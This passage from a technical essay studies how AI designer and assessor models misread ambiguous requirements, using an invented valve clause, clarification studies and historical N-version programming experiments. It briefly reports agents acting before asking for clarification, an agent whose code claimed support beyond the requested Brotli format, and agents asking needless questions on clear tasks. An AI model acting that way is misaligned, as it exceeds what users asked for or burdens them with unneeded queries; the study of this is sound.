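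There are also reasons to expect models to differ. The checkout task produced three different solutions, and ambiguous text made programs conflict somewhat more often in the code-generation study. Companies add different private data, and agents receive different background instructions. In the Chinese study, even sentences with nearly the same structure produced different patterns of interpretation. Two models that misread one clause in the same way may therefore disagree about the next, so a useful test needs many clauses.

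### A protocol for measuring joint readings

The following test would measure shared misreading directly:

1. Collect requirements with at least two known readings, preferably from unpublished specifications. Ask the people who wanted each system which reading they intended, and record the answer before running any model.
2. For each requirement, find inputs on which the readings give different outputs. Add an input on which they all agree, to catch programs that simply don't work.
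3. Choose several model families and use each one both as a designer and as an assessor. Start every run in a new conversation.
4. Have the designer write a program from the specification. Run it on the chosen inputs and identify its reading from the outputs.
5. Give the assessor the specification and ask for the correct output on a list of inputs. Mix the revealing inputs with ordinary ones, because an odd sequence by itself might alert the assessor to the ambiguity. Do not show it the designer's code, since Konstantinou and colleagues found that seeing faulty code makes a model's tests less effective.
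6. Record separately any run in which the model asks a question or points out the ambiguity.
7. Repeat the test with wording that allows only the intended reading. Errors that remain are slips or gaps in knowledge, like the agents' circle mistake in the experiment by Ron and colleagues.

Each model needs repeated runs because its reading may vary. If all k runs give the same reading, one can be 95% confident that other readings occur in less than a fraction ε of runs, where k = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε). Richter and Papadakis use this formula to decide how many programs to sample. Ruling out a second reading that occurs in 5% of runs at this confidence level takes 59 runs that agree. If only 20 runs agree, a second reading could still occur in up to 14% of runs.

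The assessor's expected outputs show how it reads the text, but it may still overlook a faulty program. Testers can also show it programs that implement each reading and record which ones it accepts.

### The valve clause worked through

The engineers meant the valve to close after any three values above 80 bar. A reader might instead require three in a row, or three among the last five values. Three inputs identify the reading:

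| Reading | 81, 82, 83 | 82, 81, 79, 83 | 82, 79, 79, 79, 81, 79, 83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in a row | closes | stays open | stays open |
| Three of the last five | closes | closes | stays open |
| Any three (intended) | closes | closes | closes |

Without the longest input, a program that looks only at the last five values would seem correct. A program that leaves the valve open on 81, 82, 83 fits none of the readings of the requirement and goes into a separate category.

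Suppose a designer from one model family and an assessor from another each run 20 times. The results below are invented. The designer takes the clause as three in a row 16 times, three of the last five once, and any three 3 times. The assessor's counts are 12, 2 and 6. Pairing every designer run with every assessor run gives 400 pairs:

| Designer's reading | Assessor: three in a row | Assessor: three of the last five | Assessor: any three | Total |
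|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three in a row | 192 | 32 | 96 | 320 |
| Three of the last five | 12 | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| Any three (intended) | 36 | 6 | 18 | 60 |
| Total | 240 | 40 | 120 | 400 |

The two sides share a misreading in 194 pairs (192 + 2), or 48.5%. They agree on the intended reading in only 18 pairs, so when they agree about this clause, they are wrong 92% of the time. In another 44 pairs both are wrong but in different ways, and a comparison would reveal the problem if it included an input on which the two readings give different results.

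The designer misreads the clause in 340 pairs, and the assessor repeats the misreading in 194 of them, or 57%. If the assessor came from the designer's model family and had the same tendencies, it would repeat 76%. Using an assessor from a different family helps in this example, but most of the designer's misreadings would still pass the assessment.

The same runs would still be useful if the engineers had meant three in a row. Only the labels would change, and the 192 pairs in the top-left cell would count as correct agreements. A buyer can therefore measure how models tend to read a clause before knowing what its authors intended, and then ask the authors.

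This table cannot show whether the two families tend to misread the *same clauses*. Because the designer and assessor runs are separate, every cell is simply the product of its row and column counts, divided by 20 × 20 to give a proportion. Any tendency to go wrong on the same clauses appears only when the test covers many of them. Suppose it covers 20 ambiguous clauses, each with one known misreading, and records the reading that each model takes most often:

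| | Assessor misreads | Assessor reads as intended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer misreads | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Designer reads as intended | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 20 |

If the two models' misreadings were unrelated, both models would misread about 8 × 6 / 20 = 2.4 of the same clauses. Nogueira and colleagues use the same formula to calculate how many tests two programs should both fail by chance. An overlap of five or more clauses would occur by chance about 1.8% of the time, so these invented results would be fairly good evidence of a shared tendency.

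Shared misreadings would not show that the tendency is peculiar to AI, because some clauses may mislead almost any reader. Giving the same 20 clauses to people who know the field would help check this. If they make the same five misreadings, replacing the AI assessor with a person would not help much with those clauses. If they don't, a human assessor could catch errors that a second model would miss.

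In this example, the assessor repeats five of the designer's eight misreadings, or 62%. The earlier estimate of escaped errors depended on this proportion, but eight misreadings are far too few to measure it well. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 91%. Narrowing it to roughly ten points either way would take about 90 misread clauses, and at this designer's rate of misreading, the test would need about 230 ambiguous clauses to produce that many. A research group could run a test of that size, but a buyer with one specification would do better to test the few clauses whose misreading would cause the most harm.

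## Finding the requirements that readers are likely to misread

A buyer who wants to test only the most dangerous clauses must first find them, perhaps among hundreds. The easiest method is to ask a model which clauses are unclear. A more thorough method is to have a model write many programs from the text, group them by behaviour, look for inputs on which the groups differ, and turn each difference into a question.

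### Asking a model whether the text is clear

In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 300 ordinary programming tasks and 300 unclear versions, and asked which were clear. Of the unclear versions, 100 were ambiguous, 100 contradictory and 100 incomplete. The models scored between −0.10 and 0.47 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect sorting and about 0 for guessing.

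If a model is equally good at recognising clear and unclear texts, a score of 0.47 means that it labels about 73.5% of each correctly. Such a model would be less useful on a real specification, where most clauses are presumably clear. If 10 clauses out of 300 were ambiguous, it would catch about 7 of them but also flag about 77 of the 290 clear ones. Almost every model was worse at identifying ambiguity than contradiction or incompleteness. When the researchers asked what was wrong with a text, the models nearly always gave an unclear or irrelevant explanation.

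Some models miss little ambiguity because they flag almost every text. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Claude 3.5 caught 97% of the texts that contained a word with two meanings, but only 51% of the texts it flagged were ambiguous. If the test contained equal numbers of clear and ambiguous texts, it must also have flagged about 94% of the clear ones.

These are older models, but several studies from 2026 tested whether newer ones notice a gap while working and ask about it. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deleted between one and three details from each of 419 programming tasks, so a model needed to ask an average of about 1.6 questions per task. GPT-5 asked 0.7 on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.3. Letting Claude reason for longer did not make it ask more. Several models usually asked about missing units or decimal places, but even the best asked about missing comparison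 rules only 12.5% of the time. Three of the five models tested without extended reasoning never asked about the order of events, which is close to what the valve clause leaves unclear.

Agents can also overlook a gap because they see only the text. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.4 asked about 23%. Claude asked about only 11% when it could read the task but not inspect the database. A request to count "quick pit stops" looks complete until someone has to write the query and finds no definition of "quick". A buyer should therefore let the model attempt the work before it reports which clauses are unclear.

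The newest agents do better when told to ask questions. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from paid freelance software jobs and told agents to question a simulated client before writing any code. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without the client, 49% after questioning the client, and 75% when given the full requirements from the start. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models, scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted. But these job requests left out whole requirements, and a missing requirement is probably easier to notice than a second meaning in a sentence that seems to have only one.

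### Grouping programs by what they do

A model that doesn't report an ambiguity may still reveal it by writing programs that behave differently. *ClarifyGPT* (2023) used such differences to decide when a model should ask a question. Jia and colleagues, whose example of "repeating" connections appeared earlier, built on this idea in their work on repairing ambiguous requirements. Their procedure for grouping programs is:

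1. Have the model write 20 programs from the text, with enough randomness for them to vary.
2. Have the model write test inputs that cover normal and unusual cases.
3. Run every program on every input.
4. Put two programs in the same group if their outputs match on all the inputs.
5. Divide the size of each group by 20 to estimate p, the probability that the model produces that behaviour.
6. Calculate the *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely the programs are spread across groups:

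> H = −Σ p ln p

The entropy is zero if all the programs behave alike, and it rises as they form more groups or divide more evenly among them. In the invented valve test, out of 20 times, the designer read the clause as three in a row 16 times, any three 3 times, and three of the last five once, so the entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.15 ln 0.15 + 0.05 ln 0.05), or about 0.61. An even split between two readings would give 0.69, and a 19-to-1 split would give 0.20.

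ClarifyGPT treats a text as ambiguous if its entropy is above zero. But entropy measures only disagreement, so a 19-to-1 split among programs gives 0.20 whether the 19 are right or wrong. Jia and colleagues therefore added a second measure, *example consistency*, which is the average share of the text's worked examples that the programs get right. Their method treats a text as unambiguous only if the entropy is 0 and the example consistency is 1.

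### From a difference to a question

The groups depend on which inputs the programs run on. For the 20 valve programs:

| Pressure values tested | Sizes of the groups | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 81, 82, 83 | 20 | 0 |
| Also 82, 81, 79, 83 | 16 and 4 | 0.50 |
| Also 82, 79, 79, 79, 81, 79, 83 | 16, 3 and 1 | 0.61 |

If a model interprets the clause as three in a row, it may not produce a test sequence that distinguishes the readings. Jia and colleagues mention an alternative, differential fuzzing, in which a tool generates many inputs and looks for any on which the programs behave differently.

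Random inputs are much better at distinguishing between readings of a clause if they are close to the limits it mentions. Suppose each test has four pressure values, each equally likely to be above or below 80. Two of the 16 possible patterns, high-high-low-high and high-low-high-high, distinguish "three in a row" from "any three". A set of 23 random tests has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one value in five is above 80, the same chance requires 233 tests.

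The shortest input that separates the groups usually makes a good question, such as "If the pressure values are 82, 81, 79 and 83, should the valve close?" An engineer can answer this without noticing that the clause has two meanings.

Models often write less useful questions. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, the text includes the instruction "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". Only 10% of DeepSeek-V3's programs applied both steps to the vowels, as intended. The other 90% swapped the case of the consonants alone. The researchers tried a version of ClarifyGPT that answers its own questions using the text's examples. Four of its five questions had nothing to do with whether to swap the case of vowels, and its answer to the fifth was inconclusive. After it added these answers to the text, none of DeepSeek's programs passed.

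Jia and colleagues' own method, SpecFix, edits the text instead of asking a question. It chooses the largest group of programs that passes all the examples. If no group passes them all, it takes a program from the largest group and corrects it until it does. It then asks the model to edit the text slightly so that it allows the chosen behaviour and excludes the rejected behaviour. For the vowel task, adding the word "Additionally" before the second step made every program correct.

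In tests with three models on two standard sets of programming tasks, SpecFix changed about 24% of the texts. On those texts, the average share of programs that passed hidden tests rose from 46% to 61% when the same model edited the text and wrote the programs. When a different model wrote the programs, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, and it fell in three of the twelve combinations. This is partly because SpecFix picks texts that the editing model has trouble with, which leaves other models less room to improve. But some edits probably also corrected one model's peculiar reading rather than wording that would mislead readers in general.

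Most of the benefit seems to come from the examples. On one set of tasks with GPT-4o, reducing entropy alone improved the pass rate by 0.9%, increasing example consistency alone improved it by 4.2%, and doing both improved it by 6.8%.

When a specification has no examples, SpecFix favours the most common behaviour. In the valve test, that behaviour would be wrong, since 16 of the 20 programs require three readings in a row. SpecFix might therefore change the clause to "three consecutive readings". New programs would then all agree and the entropy would be zero, but the specification would clearly state something the engineers did not want. For an important clause, asking a person is much safer.

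### When every program shares the misreading

Grouping cannot reveal a misreading that a model makes every time. DeepSeek-V3 made the same misreading in all 20 of its programs for the "repeating" connections task, so the entropy was zero and ClarifyGPT's rule would have classed the text as clear.

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, explain this by separating the meanings a text allows from those a particular model can act on. Their example is the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only one of the films will give the same answer every time, even though the question is ambiguous. On average, even the strongest model they tested could give far fewer valid answers than the questions allowed.

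More readers would help if they interpreted the text independently. The earlier formula for repeated runs of a model, ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q), also gives the number of independent readers needed for a 95% chance that at least one takes a reading held by a share q of all readers:

| Share with the minority reading | Readers needed for a 95% chance | Chance that 20 readers include one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 14 | 99% |
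| 1 in 10 | 29 | 88% |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 18% |

Twenty programs from one model are less likely to reveal a minority reading than programs from 20 independent readers. Suppose half of all models take the minority reading in one run out of five, and the other half never take it. Across all models, one run in ten takes the minority reading, so 29 independent readers would have a 95% chance of including at least one who takes it. But 29 runs of one randomly chosen model have a 50% chance of producing it. More runs can't raise that figure, because half the time the buyer will have picked a model that never takes the minority reading.

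Language models can be very consistent even when a specification is ambiguous. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang and colleagues compared pairs of programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote from deliberately ambiguous versions of 164 tasks. Only 17.5% of the pairs passed different sets of tests.

### Other ways to find a second reading

One remedy is to ask a model for every meaning that a reasonable engineer might give the clause. A model that always writes code requiring three consecutive readings may still be able to list "any three readings" as a possible meaning of "for three readings". Tang and colleagues use a similar method. They repeatedly ask a model for all the plausible answers to a question, have it rewrite the question to fit each answer, and then ask it each rewritten question several times. They keep an answer only if the model reliably gives it again.

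For the valve, the model could rewrite the clause once for each meaning it lists and write several programs from each version. If the programs behave as their version requires, the model can act on that meaning, and an engineer can judge whether the original clause allows it. The method still can't find a meaning that the model never lists, perhaps because that meaning depends on how one plant's sensors behave.

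Using models from several families may also help, but more of the differences will come from ordinary errors. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, ambiguity raised the share of conflicting pairs of programs on the same 164 tasks from 6.8% to 17.5% when all the programs came from DeepSeek-V3, and from 30.6% to 36.5% when they came from several models. Most of the conflicts between models therefore occurred even when the text was clear. Taking several programs from each family and comparing the families' most common behaviours should remove some of this noise.

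People who know the field may have experience that no model has. Asking each of them separately what the valve should do on a particular sequence is better than asking whether the clause is clear, because people also settle on one meaning without noticing. Choosing the right people can matter more than having many. If half the plant's engineers would take the clause to mean "any three", asking five of them gives about a 97% chance of hearing that reading. Their time is expensive, though, and people who helped write the specification may be too familiar with its purpose to see how an outsider could misread it.

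If the specification contains worked examples, running the programs on them is an easy check. It would have exposed the error in the "repeating" connections task, because all 20 programs got the example wrong. Jia and colleagues describe a similar task that asked for the surface area of a pyramid but did not specify whether "height" meant vertical height or slant height. DeepSeek's programs all behaved alike and failed the example. But an example helps only if the different readings give different results for it, and they give the same result for 81, 82, 83. An example may also be wrong.

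A reviewer can also check finished code for choices that the specification did not settle. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses a second model to do this. On 40 small tasks from open-source Python projects, the tool listed 262 choices, including 116 that the second model found and the programming agent had not reported. In one demonstration, the agent was asked to add support for the Brotli compression format, but its code advertised support for every format that an underlying library could handle.

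### False alarms

Programs can differ because of a bug as well as an unclear sentence. Fang and colleagues tested ClarifyGPT with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the tasks with deleted details. Only 14% to 20% of its questions were about a detail known to be missing. Some of the others may have been about real gaps that the people who prepared the tasks had not recorded, but many were probably unnecessary.

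CONTRA is the researchers' attempt to filter out such questions. It starts with a list of possible questions, each with two plausible answers, and drops any that the text already answers or that don't concern the program's required behaviour. For each remaining question:

1. A model writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second.
2. The tool runs all six programs on at least seven inputs.
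3. For each answer and input, the tool accepts an output if at least two of the three programs produce it.
4. It keeps the question if the accepted outputs for the two answers differ on at least one input.

For the valve, the tool would keep a question about whether the three readings must be consecutive, because the two answers lead to different outputs on the sequence 82, 81, 79, 83. A bug in one program is unlikely to affect the result because the other two outvote it. However, the tool may wrongly drop a question if it never tries an input on which the answers lead to different outputs.

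With this filter, 36% to 59% of the questions asked were about a missing detail, depending on the model. CONTRA still found only 35% to 44% of the missing details within its limit of five questions per task. The effect on the finished programs was small. GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 64.6% of tasks, compared with 62.5% when it decided for itself whether to ask.

Simply telling a model to ask more questions can also make it repeat them. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user who could clarify them. An instruction to ask for clarification reduced the model's wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation but increased its repeated questions from 0.12 to 1.83.

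Agents can ask too few questions or too many. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), agents made changes before asking for clarification in 39% of 495 runs on ambiguous tasks. On clear tasks, they asked needless questions in 2.6% to 17.3% of runs, depending on the model. A buyer who only counts an agent's questions could easily mistake one that asks too many for a careful one.

### Which clauses to check first

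Nobody can investigate every ambiguity, so it makes sense to rank clauses by the harm a misreading would cause. Fang and colleagues' tool ranks choices partly by how much they affect, what triggers them and how easily someone can reverse them. Krentsel and colleagues recommend that agents get explicit approval before any action that is irreversible or visible outside the system.

A rough calculation can show whether a question is worth asking. The expected loss is the chance that a misreading goes unnoticed, multiplied by the number of failures it would cause and the cost of each. Suppose it costs $100 to get an answer from an engineer and the system will run for a year. The other figures are also invented:

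| Clause | Failures in a year if misread | Cost of each failure | Total loss if misread | Ask if the chance of misreading exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the valve if the pressure is above 80 bar for three readings | 0.1 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | 0.1% |
| Record the pressure every minute | 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 | 5% |
| List recent alarms first | 1,000 | $0.05 | $50 | Not worth asking |

If 20 programs agree about a clause, a reading held by up to 14% of readers could still have gone unnoticed, at the 95% confidence level, even if the programs were 20 independent readers. That risk is too high for the valve clause and the pressure record, so the buyer should ask about both even though their entropy is zero. The alarm list isn't worth a question even if the programs are evenly split, because asking would be more trouble than the mistake. Entropy is more useful for choosing between clauses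 whose misreading would do similar harm.

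## Clarifying a requirement and checking that the clarification worked

Once a buyer has decided that a clause is worth a question, somebody has to ask it, turn the answer into better wording and find out whether readers now understand the clause. The work has five steps:

1. Ask what the system should do with an input on which the known readings give different results.
2. Put the question to a person who knows what the system is for.
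3. Rewrite the clause so that it states the whole rule behind the answer.
4. Replace the old text in every reader's copy.
5. Give the new text to readers who have not seen the old one, and test them on inputs that it does not mention.

### The valve clause, reworded twice

The buyer asks the plant's engineers whether the valve should close on the values 82, 81, 79 and 83. The question doesn't mention resets or consecutive values, so it doesn't hint at an answer. The engineers say yes, because the sensor sometimes reports a false low value. If two engineers gave different answers, the plant would have to decide what it wanted before anyone touched the text. Here they agree, and the writer adds a sentence:

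> Close the valve if the pressure is above 80 bar for three readings. A single low reading does not restart the count.

New readers now close the valve on 82, 81, 79, 83, and the clause seems fixed. But some of them may conclude that two low values in a row do restart the count:

| Pressure values | If two low values in a row restart the count | If low values never restart it (intended) |
|---|---|---|
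| 82, 81, 79, 83 | closes | closes |
| 82, 81, 79, 79, 83 | stays open | closes |

A test that reused the engineers' own example would have passed this wording. Only a new input exposes the fault.

The clause also omits when the count starts again. If it never does, three stray high values in ten years will close the valve. Suppose the engineers, when asked, want a new count only after an operator reopens the valve. The writer tries again:

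> Count the pressure values above 80 bar since an operator last opened the valve. Values of 80 bar or less do not change the count. Close the valve when the count reaches three. (The sensor sometimes reports a false low value.)

The reason in brackets is worth including because a programmer who doesn't know about the sensor might restore the reset, thinking it improves the rule. Vouk and McAllister noticed that developers readily depart from a written specification when they think they have a valid generalisation or when part of the text seems illogical.

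The new test should include two sequences. The first is 82, 81, 79, 79, 83. The second is 81, 82, 83, then, after the valve reopens, a single 84, which should leave it open.

If a program already exists, it is also useful to compare it with the corrected version. Vouk and McAllister describe listing the inputs on which the two programs' outputs should differ, then running both programs on the same inputs. Each of the four pressure values after an opening can be high or low, which gives 16 patterns. Only high-high-low-high and high-low-high-high should give a new result. A difference on any of the other 14 means the change altered something else.

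In two programs from the NASA navigation project, a partial correction of the 12-bit fault introduced a more serious fault because the new code overwrote an input variable.

### When a model answers for the customer

Asking a model to clarify a requirement is faster than asking the engineers, but the model's guess may become part of the specification. The designer and the assessor will then both follow that guess, and both will have read the text correctly even if the guess is wrong.

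Take a clause that 60% of readers misread. Suppose a model answers the question about it and is no better than the average reader, while an engineer would be wrong 5% of the time. Assume that both sides follow whatever answer they get:

| What the two sides work from | Both wrong | They differ | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unclear clause | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| The model's answer | 60% | 0% | 40% |
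| The engineer's answer | 5% | 0% | 95% |

The model's answer raises joint misreading from 36% to 60% and removes the disagreements that might have alerted somebody. If a share w of readers misread a clause, an official answer reduces joint misreading only if its chance of being wrong is below w². That limit is 36% for this clause, which 60% of readers misread, and 4% for a clause that 20% misread. An official answer that is only as reliable as the average reader's interpretation therefore always increases joint misreading.

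In the vowel task described earlier, no program passed once a model's answers to its own questions had gone into the text.

The engineer's answer can also be wrong, and agreement between the designer and the assessor would hide that error too, so the specification should record who answered each question. If only a model has answered, the clause should stay marked as open, and the assessor should see that mark.

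### Calculating the gain

Suppose a better wording cuts the share of readers who misread a clause from 60% to 10%, a sixfold reduction. If the designer and the assessor err independently given the text, the chance that both misread it falls 36-fold, from 36% (0.6²) to 1% (0.1²).

The condition about independence matters a great deal. If two readers' errors on the clause have correlation r, both misread it with probability:

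> w² + r × w(1 − w)

| Correlation r | Both misread the old text | Both misread the new text | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 1% | 36-fold |
| 0.2 | 41% | 2.8% | 15-fold |
| 0.56 | 49% | 6% | 8-fold |
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 6-fold |

Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 among three strong AI judges. Those judges compared answers rather than interpreting requirements, so the third row is only an illustration. The last row applies to two copies of a model that always resolves the clause the same way.

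Clarification also makes agreement between readers better evidence that their reading is correct. When two independent readers agreed about the old clause, both were wrong 69% of the time. Under the new wording, the figure is about 1%, or 7% if r is 0.56.

A buyer who wants to claim such a gain has to measure the new share, and a small test gives only a rough estimate. If 2 of 20 new readers misread the clause, the true share could be as high as 32% at the 95% confidence level. At 32%, two independent readers would both misread it about 10% of the time, which is less than a fourfold improvement on 36%. If 29 new readers all understand the clause, that is enough to show, with the same confidence, that fewer than one reader in ten still misreads it.

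### Questions and answers in the human experiments

*Development of N-Version Software Samples for an Experiment in Software Fault Tolerance* (Lauterbach, 1987) gives the most detailed record of a clarification procedure, the one used in the 1985 NASA project in which twenty teams at four universities wrote the navigation program. A student first discussed a problem with a teammate, then emailed any remaining question to an assistant at the university. The assistant forwarded general questions to a coordinator at the Research Triangle Institute, who sent each question and its answer to every team. The coordinators issued final announcements on the ten most disputed issues.

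The coordinators answered 242 questions. Of these, 36% revealed ambiguities in the specification and 12% revealed errors. A further 9% returned to earlier questions because a team had not accepted the answer it got.

Sharing the answers seems to have saved work. The UCLA teams started two weeks late and could already read the answers to many questions. They asked 35 questions, while the other three universities averaged 69. Lauterbach had expected such a difference, but the UCLA students may also have differed in other ways.

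Delivery was harder because messages took longer to reach some universities than others, and large messages took longer than small ones, so updates could arrive in the wrong order. The coordinators had to take extra care that everyone knew which update replaced which. Vouk and McAllister later suggested a linked document that would hold the specification, the answers and the reference material together.

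AI agents can have the same problem if one conversation contains both an old clause and its correction. Starting a new conversation with only the current specification avoids this.

Even after all the questions and announcements, nine of the twenty programs used a wrong rule for isolating sensors, a point on which the text was unclear. Either nobody had asked about that rule, or the answer had not settled it for those teams. Lauterbach estimated that having one or two programmers build the program beforehand as a trial would have made about half of the questions unnecessary.

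Bishop's figure of 150 questions per team is hard to reconcile with this record, because twenty teams would then have sent 3,000. Lauterbach's count of about 12 per team is more likely to be right, since her institute received and classified the questions. The larger figure might include messages that teams received. If so, the teams asked about as many questions as those in the later Iowa and Rockwell flight-control project, which averaged 11, and the number of questions is little help in judging which specification was clearer.

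#### The two flight-control projects

Between these projects, a UCLA group had six teams write versions of a flight-control program in six languages. Only two of the 93 faults in these programs were shared specification faults, and both came from delivery problems rather than wording. The group then tightened its procedure to prevent such problems.

The timing of the discoveries is less reassuring than the total. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes the UCLA group's breakdown of the 93 faults. The teams removed 82 before acceptance, later testing revealed 5, and code inspection revealed 6. One identical pair was among the 82 and another was among the 5. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, but it would not be surprising if shared faults survived testing more often than others.

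The later project, described in *Improving the N-version programming process through the evolution of a design paradigm* (Lyu and He, 1993), used the tightened procedure. Its 15 teams programmed an automatic aircraft landing from a revised specification of an existing problem, so they started with a text that others had already corrected, much as Lauterbach had recommended. No specification faults remained after acceptance testing, and the project also gained more from voting. Bishop reports that a group of three programs failed about 13 times less often than a single program, compared with 4 times in the NASA project.

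The clarification procedure was not the only reason for this result. Lyu, Horgan and London (1993) also report, in *A Coverage Analysis Tool for the Effectiveness of Software Testing*, that diagrams certified by the US Federal Aviation Administration specified all the algorithms. The coordinator commented on each team's design, and the teams received 133 files of test data for their modules. Such comments and data convey how the coordinator interpreted the specification, as well as what it says. The final tests were also much more extensive than in earlier projects. Between the first acceptance test and the second, the remaining faults fell from about 0.5 to 0.05 per thousand lines of code. Some of the faults removed through testing may have been specification faults.

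### The same task on a faulty and a corrected text

The NASA navigation task offers a rare chance to compare readers of the same requirements before and after correction. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, set the twenty programs of 1985 beside 34 that teams at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote in 2002. The Hong Kong teams worked from a mature version of the specification. Both sets of programs went through nearly the same 1,200 tests, which makes it possible to compare the faults:

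| Fault | Wording in 1985 | 1985 programs | 2002 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left values uncomputed for a sensor that had already failed | Unclear | 15 of 20 (75%) | None listed |
| Used a wrong rule for isolating sensors | Ambiguous | 9 of 20 (45%) | None listed |
| Misplaced or misused a voting routine | Changed late | 9 of 20 (45%) | None |
| Did not cut inputs to 12 bits properly | Explicit | 11 of 20 (55%) | 4 of 34 (12%) |
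| Rounded a displayed value incorrectly | Described | 10 of 20 (50%) | 5 of 34 (15%) |

The three faults linked to unclear or changing text are missing from the 2002 list, but the two that occurred under clear text reappeared. This is what one would expect if the corrections worked. Cai and colleagues classify all the shared faults of 2002 as design or implementation errors.

But the last two rows also show how much else had changed. The 12-bit instruction was already explicit in 1985, so better wording can explain little of the fall from 55% to 12%. The Hong Kong teams had four undergraduates instead of two graduate students. They wrote in C instead of Pascal, worked in another country 17 years later, and had 12 weeks instead of 10. Cai and colleagues also credit better programming courses and a more orderly procedure. Division by zero, for example, crashed several of the 1985 programs but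 did not appear in 2002, probably because students had learned to guard against it.

The 12-bit fault, which became about 4.7 times less common, can serve as a rough control. If the same general improvements had reduced the isolation error by that factor, and the wording had made no difference, about 3 of the 34 teams would still have made the error. The chance that none would is about 3%. So the corrected text probably helped, although the disappearance of division by zero shows that different faults can decline at very different rates. A fault absent from 34 programs may still affect up to 8% of teams, at the 95% confidence level.

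Clear wording didn't prevent new shared faults, either. In 2002, 13 of the 34 programs assigned the display mode wrongly, though Cai and colleagues describe the display algorithm as clearly stated. Two programs picked at random from the 34 would both contain the fault 14% of the time. Cai and colleagues suspect that programmers neglected the display because it was simple and less critical. Rewording the specification would do little about such a fault, but an assessor who tests the easy parts carefully might catch it.

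### Worked examples

A worked example is the easiest addition to a clause. "After 82, 81, 79, 79, 83, the valve is closed" takes one line, and an engineer can check it without programming. It rules out every interpretation that would leave the valve open on that input, including some that nobody has thought of.

A set of examples protects only against misreadings that affect the outputs it contains. The NASA acceptance tests worked much like a set of examples, because a team whose program failed a test received the inputs and the correct outputs. The tests checked which sensors a program marked as failed, but not whether it reported the whole system as operational. Lauterbach ran 18 of the accepted programs on 25,000 further inputs. One program always reported that the system was working, and another always reported that it had failed. The second program was wrong on almost 65% of the inputs,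 if the majority result of the programs is taken as correct.

Choosing examples is therefore much like choosing test inputs. The launch-interceptor specification came with fifteen worked examples, but 18 of the agents' 48 accepted programs still used the wrong circle. An example with an obtuse triangle might have prevented this mistake.

Examples can also be wrong. The NASA coordinators found incorrect outputs in some of their test cases and had to send corrected ones. A wrong example is as dangerous as a wrong answer from a model, since the designer and the assessor may both trust it. If an example conflicts with the rule beside it, a reader should report the conflict rather than choose between them.

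It also makes sense to test the new wording on a few inputs that the model hasn't been given as examples. If every test case was also an example, the model may reproduce the results it was shown without being able to apply the rule to other inputs.

### Formal notation

Formal notation goes further, because it fixes the result for every input it covers. Let p(i) be the i-th pressure value and s the number of values received before an operator last opened the valve. The intended rule is:

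> Close the valve at value t if at least three values of i with s < i ≤ t have p(i) > 80.

An analyst who understood the original sentence as three in a row would have written:

> Close the valve at value t if p(t) > 80, p(t − 1) > 80 and p(t − 2) > 80.

Both rules are precise, but only the first is what the engineers want. Whoever translates the English into symbols has to choose a reading, and if they choose the wrong one and nobody notices, the wrong rule becomes the official text. Competent designers and assessors will then agree on the wrong rule, and theorem provers will check against it. Using two translators doesn't remove the risk. In Shashank's experiment, two models formalised one requirement separately, and both versions had the same unintended meaning.

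The remedy is to ask the same question about the formula as about the English version. The first rule closes the valve on the sequence 82, 81, 79, 83, while the second leaves it open. The engineers can reject the second rule from that result without learning the notation.

Opinions differ about how many shared faults formal notation would have prevented in the NASA project. McAllister and colleagues believed that the teams could have avoided most, if not all, of them with more formal notation, stricter unit testing and better tools for measuring test coverage, but this does not separate the effect of notation from that of the other two changes. Vouk and McAllister later took the more cautious view that most of the subtle faults would have remained. This view fits the evidence better, because many of the shared faults occurred where the English was already clear.

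Notation also influences readers. *An Empirical Investigation of the Effect of Formal Specifications on Program Diversity* (McVittie, Yamamoto and Kelly, 1992) examines nine versions of a communication protocol written from specifications in three formal languages, and cites experimental evidence that a language's syntax and semantics can strongly affect the resulting program. People new to a notation may misread it, so a formal clause also needs testing on new readers.

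### The dispute over added detail

A more detailed specification leaves less room for misreading, but it may also make separately written programs too similar for a comparison to reveal their faults. Avizienis's group argued about this with Knight and Leveson in the late 1980s.

The launch-interceptor specification was 6 pages long, and the one for the UCLA flight-control program was 64. Avizienis and his colleagues considered the launch task too small to allow much diversity, and Knight and Leveson's procedure too casual. Avizienis regards rules about isolating teams and communicating with them as part of N-version programming. He conjectured that rigorously applying his group's method would have removed most of the students' faults before acceptance.

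Knight and Leveson answered that their specification was short because they had deliberately left out the algorithms. They objected that the UCLA specification prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures. They quoted a report in which the UCLA group admitted that part of the logic was overspecified and that programmers had generally worked through the figures from top to bottom. The teams also had to output certain intermediate results for comparison, which partly determined how they organised their calculations. When one disagreement arose from internal variables that the specification did not mention, the group proposed a rule against introducing such variables.

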